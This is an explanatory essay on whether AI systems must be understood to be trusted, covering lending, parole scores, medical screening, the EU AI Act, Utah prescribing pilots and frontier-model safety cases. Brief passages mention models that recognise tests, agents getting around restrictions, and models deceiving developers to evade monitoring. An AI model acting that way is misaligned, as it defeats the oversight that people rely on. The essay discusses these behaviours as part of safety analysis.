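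Hill calls human thinking "safe", which overstates the case, given the harm people have done to one another. But the scale at which a network operates strengthens his reply. A loan officer with an odd prejudice affects 250 applicants a month, and a colleague may notice, whereas a network with an odd fault affects all 10,000, and if every branch uses it, no colleague is left to decide differently. The double-standard argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a refused applicant needs to see the network's weights, but it doesn't show that the bank can do without people who can find out why the network fails.

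### Trust without looking inside

In 2022 a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech made a bolder claim. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argued that people who want to know whether to trust an AI system need to be able to run it, and don't need to understand it:

1. To trust a system with a task is to expect that it will behave as the task requires.
2. Anyone who can run the system whenever they like, on any input, can gather evidence about how it behaves.
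3. Reading a complex system without running it is not enough, because people can't foresee everything it will do.
4. Being able to run the system at will is therefore both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, and interpretability is neither.

Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines on this basis, and patients gradually stop checking their pulse after getting a pacemaker. Even when engineers wrote the software themselves, they run it rather than relying only on reading the code.

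Shen accepts that looking inside a model can save work. One image model recognised chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in the picture. Someone who discovers this by looking inside knows that the model may fail on sauce without a spoon, and doesn't need to collect thousands of photographs to find out. Looking inside can also reveal a problem before anyone has defined exactly what the system should do. Shen thinks this approach is much better for exposing faults than for proving that a system will work.

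Shen's conclusion depends on treating AI as a tool, meaning a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. That description suits a program that reads scans, but an agent's later inputs depend on what it has already done and on how websites and people have responded. A tester can't go back to a past run and see what would have happened if the agent had clicked something else. Shen could answer that even a model that recognises tests is a fixed function, so a tester who reproduced the exact conditions of real use would see how it really behaves. That is right in principle, but nobody can reproduce all those conditions, and the rule of three shows how many trials even a modest claim requires.

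Shen's standard is also hard to meet, because most people affected by an AI system can't run it, and some don't know it exists. If someone has to run a system to judge whether to trust it, a prisoner with a high COMPAS score can't judge, and neither can a parole board that receives only the score.

### Reasons to contest a decision

In 2016 a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost perfect record in prison, after the risk-scoring software COMPAS gave him a high score. He found that one answer on his form was wrong. But the software's maker treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score.

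His case illustrates an argument that several philosophers have made:

1. People should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them.
2. To challenge the reasoning behind a decision, they have to know what it was.
3. Nobody can tell them how an opaque system reached its output.
4. Institutions should therefore not let opaque systems make such decisions.

People also need reasons before a decision, so that they can plan. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), Vaassen argues that people need explanations to keep the ability to shape their lives around their own goals. An applicant who knows that the bank considers debt can pay some off before applying. Kate Vredenburgh, whose work Buijsman summarises, bases a right to explanation on people's ability to speak up for their own interests, when planning ahead and when correcting mistakes afterwards. On this view, people's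 ability to do this themselves matters even if the outcome would have been the same.

The best reply is that people can challenge an AI system in many ways without knowing how its model works. Rodríguez needed someone to correct the answer and run the program again. An applicant turned down by a bank can check the facts it used or ask for a person to make a new decision. An institution can also publish what a system is for, how often it makes mistakes and which groups it treats worse, and the public can use that information to oppose the system as a whole.

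Buijsman has proposed this kind of disclosure but thinks it leaves a gap. Someone may accept every fact in the file and still think the decision-maker weighed them badly. To argue that, they need to know how the decision-maker weighed them. A fresh decision by a person fills the gap if that person gives reasons and is free to disagree with the system. So the argument doesn't rule out opaque systems entirely, but it does count against refusing someone just because the system gave them a low score.

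### Accurate but not accepted

Individual appeals don't settle who should have power over the public in the first place. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that AI already governs people when it ranks what they read, screens their job applications and sorts their claims for benefits. By legitimacy he means a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. In outline, his argument is:

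1. Power is legitimate in this sense only if the people subject to it can recognise it as rightful.
2. They are much less likely to do so when they get no reasons they can follow.
3. Opaque systems give them no such reasons, however accurate the systems are.
4. Opacity therefore undermines the legitimacy of rule by AI.

Abiri compares AI to social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, but the public still came to ask why a few companies should set the rules for speech, and better performance didn't settle the question. He expects people to raise the same kind of question about AI, even if it were perfectly benevolent.

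However, whether people accept a power is different from whether they ought to. Abiri himself cites a study in China in which the outward forms of law made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate. People can also accept a system they don't understand, as most of the English jurors did for strokes and kidneys. His argument is most convincing as a prediction that governments and companies will meet resistance if they rely on accuracy alone.

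Abiri also asks for less than interpretability. Where nobody can explain each output, he would accept published principles, a short letter of reasons in plain language and a reliable way to have a decision reconsidered. A government could provide all of these without knowing what happens inside the model, but the letter would have to give the real grounds for the decision. If an official invented reasons to fit the model's output, the letter would only make the problem harder to see.

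### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman tries to satisfy both sides in a 2026 paper in *Minds and Machines*. He argues that people who use AI in high-risk settings need to be able to explain the final decision, but not always the AI system that helped them reach it.

He starts from results, as London does. Without explanations, people rely too much or too little on AI and find its mistakes harder to correct, so an accurate system can still lead to worse decisions. He then adds the arguments about autonomy, contesting decisions and legitimacy. A strict rule against unexplained AI would nevertheless ban useful systems, because present methods can't explain them well enough. He therefore wants organisations to avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision itself, such as a score that a judge simply accepts or rejects. He gives three examples of better arrangements:

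- *Sepsis*: a system suggests possible diagnoses and which tests would help to decide between them. Doctors order the tests and can explain their diagnosis from the results.
- *Breast screening*: a radiologist and an AI system read each scan separately. If either suspects cancer, the patient goes for further tests.
- *Insurance claims*: a system pays the claims it scores highly and sends the others to an employee, who decides without AI help. Everyone whose claim fails can get reasons from a person.

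The bank could copy the insurer. Suppose its network approves 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly applications and refuses none. Loan officers decide the other 4,000 without seeing the score. If each officer handles 250 applications a month, the bank would need 16 officers instead of the original 40. Every refused applicant could ask an officer for the reasons, and the officers would stay in practice.

This is the most useful proposal in the debate, but it is hard to keep people's judgments independent of the machine. The officers would know that the network had not approved the cases on their desks, and might be suspicious of them. If the network sent most self-employed applicants to the slower queue, those applicants would be at a disadvantage that no refusal letter mentioned. Suggestions can also influence people. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses often accepted the first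 one when it was wrong. The sepsis design reduces this danger because doctors get test results that can contradict the system, but they may not order a test for an illness it failed to suggest.

Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, the argument from results no longer counts against it. The arguments about people's ability to speak for themselves would still apply.

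### When some experts understand

Few airline passengers can explain how a wing keeps a plane in the air, but nobody thinks they're reckless for flying. They rely on engineers who can explain it. No single engineer understands a whole airliner, but for each part there is someone who understands it, and those people can check one another's work.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why that understanding matters. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that software had pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Authorities grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. An explanation at the level Zerilli and colleagues recommend would be that the software was trying to prevent a stall. That is true, but it would not have helped engineers repair the software. They had to know which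 sensor it used and what happened when that sensor failed.

The crashes also show that expert understanding is not enough if it doesn't reach the people who need it. Some people at Boeing knew how the software worked, but the company had left it out of the pilots' manual. Passengers can reasonably rely on experts when some of them are independent of the manufacturer, have the information they need and can ground the aircraft.

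No expert has this kind of knowledge of a large AI model. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* points out that even a system experts could work out in time may stay obscure if its makers retrain it every few weeks, because a new version arrives before anyone has finished examining the old one.

Experts can still tell the public how a company trained and tested a model, and independent experts can repeat the tests. But they can't trace a failure to its cause and fix it, as engineers did with the 737 MAX, since retraining can remove a failure without revealing its cause. An outside expert who suspects a danger can't confirm it by reasoning from the design, and may have to wait until it causes harm. Users are relying almost entirely on results, so they should give the model only as much power to do harm as those results justify. They also need a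 way to stop the model quickly, and more monitoring than they would for a machine that somebody understands.

### A scan, a parole hearing and an agent

London's argument is strongest for programs that read scans. The task is narrow, doctors can often confirm the answer with a biopsy, and the patient and the hospital both want the answer to be right. A simple rule is unlikely to read an image as well. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, published in 2023, one radiologist and an AI system, reading separately, detected 261 breast cancers, while two radiologists detected 250 in the same women. A hospital with similar patients could reasonably use such a system without understanding it, as long as the hospital kept the tested version and continued to check its results. It would need new evidence before letting the system read scans alone.

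A parole score has almost none of these advantages. The data fit in a table, and simple rules have predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS. The prisoner and the board may want different things, and the board never learns whether someone it kept in prison would have offended again if released. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Courts tell judges to consider that separately, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score omits it. A judge who can't see how the score works also can't tell how far to adjust it.

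Even copying the answers onto the form is risky. If a clerk makes a mistake in 1 per cent of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

So nearly three-quarters of prisoners would have a score based on at least one wrong answer. With three entries, about 3 per cent would. A parole board that wants to use an opaque score should first have to show that the score predicts clearly better than a short list of rules, and even then the board should not refuse anyone parole on the score alone. The double-standard argument is right that the board's own judgement may be just as obscure, but that is a reason to make the board explain itself better.

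An autonomous agent is the hardest case. No simple model can replace it, so Rudin's advice doesn't help. It may take thousands of small steps, so a person can't make and explain each decision separately, as Buijsman would like. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition* gives the example of an opaque military system that mistakes an unarmed person for a threat. If the system only advises, a soldier can look at the video and see the error. If it controls a weapon that fires by itself, perhaps beyond the range of its radio link, nobody may be able to stop it. Its users also can't avoid the situations in which it goes wrong, because they don't know which situations those are.

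The paper's remedy is to rely on the trained judgement and good character of the people who deploy such systems. Those qualities matter most before the agent starts, when someone decides where to use it and what it may access or change. Even a wise supervisor may be too slow to intervene once it is running.

For now, it is reasonable to rely on such an agent only within limits that people do understand. An engineer can let it edit a copy of a program, with no access to the original, then test the result before using it. The engineer doesn't have to know how the agent works to know that deleting the copy will undo the damage. That would not be true if the agent could also send payments or file police reports. The limits need testing too, because agents have already found ways around restrictions that their makers expected to hold.

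## Do laws and safety rules require that AI systems be understood?

Very few laws or safety rules require anyone to understand how an AI system works internally. Laws on lending and automated decisions require companies to give reasons to the people they turn down, but a company can sometimes find usable reasons without knowing how its system reached the result. Newer laws on the most powerful models require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Some regulators let a system do more on its own as good results accumulate, whether or not anyone can explain those results.

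### Reasons for refusing a loan

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender must give the applicant its specific main reasons or say how to get them. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough.

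But the reasons must be the true ones, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned lenders that they must give these reasons even if their algorithm is too complex to explain. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the Act and the regulation.

The commentary describes two ways to find the main reasons behind a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Even for the bank's three-term formula, the two methods can give different answers. The table shows the points of the applicant who scored 17, with invented averages for the others:

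| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused applicant | 20 | −12 | 9 | 17 |
| Average of those who just passed | 23 | −11.2 | 9 | 20.8 |
| Average of all applicants | 21 | −8 | 9 | 22 |

The applicant lost 3 points on income and 0.8 on debt compared with people who narrowly passed, so the letter would list income first. The same applicant lost 1 point on income and 4 on debt compared with all applicants, so the letter would then list debt first. Both letters would follow the commentary.

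The bank's network makes this harder because it doesn't assign separate points for income or debt. Analysts have to estimate how much each fact mattered by changing it and running the network again, and the estimate depends on what they change it to and which other facts they keep the same. The bank can still send a letter with four reasons, but it can't be as sure that those reasons mattered most.

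### Automated decisions in Europe

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. They can also contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. The leading case on what counts as meaningful is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union.

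An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it said it had given equal weight to certain facts about her. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in concise and plain language. Neither a complicated formula nor a full description of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. That rule would have helped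 Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who could not find out how much a wrong answer had raised his COMPAS score.

Under this ruling, the bank could not satisfy a refused applicant by handing over its network's 30,100 weights. But the Court suggested that the Austrian judges might accept a statement of how far changes in the personal data would have altered the result. The bank can provide such a statement even if its network is opaque. For example, it could tell the applicant that owing 3,750 less would have been enough for approval.

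This explanation is true of the network and shows the applicant one change that would have worked, but it's less clear that it describes the principles the network applied. It doesn't show whether the network was also using their address as a stand-in for nationality. Metikoš and Van Domselaar (2025) note in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* that EU law states no clear purpose for explanations beyond helping people contest decisions, which leaves open whether a merely plausible account is good enough.

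They also point out that the GDPR's right covers only decisions made entirely by machine, so it does little for someone whose judge consulted an AI system. A bank might try to avoid the duty by having a clerk sign each refusal. The Court made that harder in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The following table summarises the European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 86*, which include the amendments of July 2026:

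| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The maker | Make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and supply instructions that give its accuracy and known risks |
| 14 | Mainly the maker | Enable the people overseeing the system to know its abilities and limits, watch for faults, overrule it and stop it |
| 86 | The organisation using the system | Explain to a person harmed by a decision what part the system played and the main elements of the decision |

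An opaque model could probably meet the EU AI Act's transparency and human oversight requirements. Article 13 requires instructions on a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and it doesn't define how much transparency is enough. Article 14 requires overseers to understand where the system fails and to interpret its output with the tools available. A bank can learn where its system fails from tests. Neither article requires anyone to know what the middle layers of a network represent.

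Article 14 also requires makers to help overseers stay aware that people tend to follow a machine too readily. Awareness may not be enough, since altered advice misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on judging AI output.

Article 86 reaches further than the GDPR because it covers cases where a person made the final decision with AI help. Like Buijsman's proposal, it concerns the decision more than the AI system. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer group BEUC calls for explanations that let people recognise when a company has violated their rights. BEUC argues that this would require the company to disclose, among other things, the system's purpose and the specific data it used.

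The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the date is now 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. It is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU says it postponed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

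Article 86 was not postponed. Under the general timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A court may have to decide whether anyone can use the right before then. The amendment also largely exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their makers significantly change the design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. A private bank that installs a lending network next year and never redesigns it could therefore remain exempt from these rules for as long as it keeps the network.

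### Conceptual soundness in banks

Bank supervisors care how a model works because a bad one can ruin a bank. In 2011 American regulators advised banks to check every important model's "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design and assumptions were consistent with published research and good practice. They also advised comparing each model's predictions with what happened.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced that advice. It keeps the term conceptual soundness but is less strict about what it involves. Examining the theory behind a model "may be important for some models", while for others it may be more practical to measure interpretability or compare the model with others. The bank could therefore justify its network by showing that a second network gives similar results.

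The guidance is not binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of a model makes the bank unsafe. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and fast-changing, and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for these systems. If the bank replaced its network with an AI agent that read each application and wrote a recommendation, the guidance would not cover the new system, even though it would be harder to understand. At the same time, the OCC, one of the regulators, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

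The change is easy to defend for a neural network, because its weights weren't derived from economic theory and an examiner has no theory to assess. But to answer the old question, a bank had to explain why it expected a model to work as well next year as it had last year, and showing that the model agrees with another one doesn't explain that.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets some medical AI operate with less supervision once it has shown good results. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

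The rule of three shows how much evidence these stages can provide. If physicians find no serious mistake in the first 100 prescriptions, and would have noticed one, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below 3 in 100. After 500 prescriptions without one, the limit falls to 6 in 1,000. If the system made a serious mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 500. This much evidence may be acceptable for skin cream, but would be far too little for a drug that can kill.

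An earlier Utah pilot, which began in January, lets software from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 per cent. Counting each class separately is sensible, because software that renews blood pressure pills reliably may still make mistakes with diabetes drugs. The random sample can reveal a pattern of errors, but it can't protect every patient. If 50 of 10,000 renewals were wrong, physicians would see about five of them, and the other 45 or so would go to patients unchecked.

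In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it had been made. The board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the software must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician. The department described such agreements as a way to find out whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from the usual rules.

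The consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) objected in May that these stages make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description, but the state intends the scheme to work that way. The objection matters most if the system or its patients change after physicians have reduced their review. For example, a new version introduced at patient 501 would get the reduced review even though only the old version had qualified for it.

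Utah went ahead with three more pilots in October, including Nolla's, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that independent clinicians now review each proposal's evidence and risks to patients, and then a working group of the medical board reviews it.

### State laws on the most powerful models

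A chatbot with a billion users has no short list of permitted treatments, and lawmakers have regulated the developers of such models rather than each use. Three American states have passed similar laws for large developers:

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
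| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's account of how it will find and limit catastrophic risks. California defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The company must explain, among other things, how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does next, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

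None of these duties requires a developer to show that anybody understands how its model reaches its outputs. A company would have to inspect a model's inner workings only if it had promised to do so in its framework. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, even if they don't know why the model passed.

California's law touches on the problem in its definition of a critical incident. The definition covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes catastrophe materially more likely. A company can report such an incident only if it notices, and Anthropic took more than two months to notice a false tip on a police website. As models do more of their reasoning where developers can't see it, developers may need to look inside them to meet this reporting duty, even though the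 law doesn't tell them to.

### Safety cases

Another approach is to make the developer argue that its system is safe. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Besides following rules, an operator has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it has controlled the risks of its particular platform. A regulator then examines the safety case.

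OpenAI began using safety cases in 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it said that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI writes and judges its own safety cases, whereas an oil company has to satisfy a regulator.

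In 2024 the researcher Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument on which a safety case for advanced AI might rest:

- *Inability*: the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.
- *Control*: it might be capable, but the safeguards around it would prevent one.
- *Trustworthiness*: it could cause a catastrophe but would not.
- *Deference*: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it to be safe.

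A developer can use tests alone to argue that a model is unable to cause harm, provided the model isn't hiding what it can do. Arguing that safeguards would keep a model under control depends more on understanding the safeguards than the model. For example, OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Engineers can test both safeguards without interpreting the model's internals, though they would still have to show that 35 seconds is soon enough.

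These arguments get weaker as models become more capable, because the models can do more and can defeat safeguards more easily. The developer then has to argue that the model would behave well even if it could get away with misbehaving. Good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of this when the model can recognise a test, so understanding its inner workings matters most here. The same difficulty applies to the AI advisers in an argument from deference.

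A safety case can also be written without a proper examination of the system. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. He concluded that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown successfully for more than 30 years, instead of examining it as they were supposed to.

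### Whether the law should require more

Without a legal requirement, companies have too little reason to pay for research into how their AI systems work. If one developer delays a model for six months to study it, its competitors gain customers, while the public gets much of the benefit of the research. A legal requirement to understand models would impose the same delay on every developer. It would also cover faults that tests can't reveal, such as a model behaving well only while people are watching.

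Lawmakers have sometimes required things that nobody yet knew how to do. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 per cent within about six years. The companies protested and won extra time, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. A legal deadline for making AI systems interpretable might also attract money and talent to the problem.

However, inspectors have instruments that measure exhaust, but none that measure how well a model is understood. A law that demanded a complete explanation would ban every leading model. If it instead required accurate descriptions of 95 per cent of a model's neurons, developers could choose easy texts to check them on, or write descriptions so broad that they always fit. A dangerous behaviour could also depend on the other 5 per cent, or on how well-described neurons work together. DeepMind's team spent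 months improving a measure of its autoencoders without knowing whether the improvement mattered, and a law could make a whole industry do the same. Even Amodei thought in 2025 that it was too early to mandate interpretability tests.

The objection is strong against a general duty to understand AI systems, but weaker against narrower duties. A regulator could test a bank's refusal letters by taking a sample, improving the factors listed in each letter to the level of a typical successful applicant, and running the network again. If the network still refused most of the applicants, the letters would be leaving out something important. The test wouldn't prove that a letter gave every reason, but it would expose a letter that cited debt when the decision was based on the applicant's address.

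Human oversight can be tested too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, with experiments, which take more resources and have to fit each setting. For example, an inspector could slip known errors into a clerk's queue and count how many the clerk stops, as Anthropic did with its testers.

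A law could require developers of the most powerful models to let outsiders plant faults in copies of a model and see how many the developer's inspectors find. If the inspectors found 16 out of 20, their true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between 56 and 94 per cent. A regulator could publish such figures for several years before setting a pass mark. A low score would show that the developer's inspections can't support a claim that its model has no hidden faults, though a high score would not prove the model safe.
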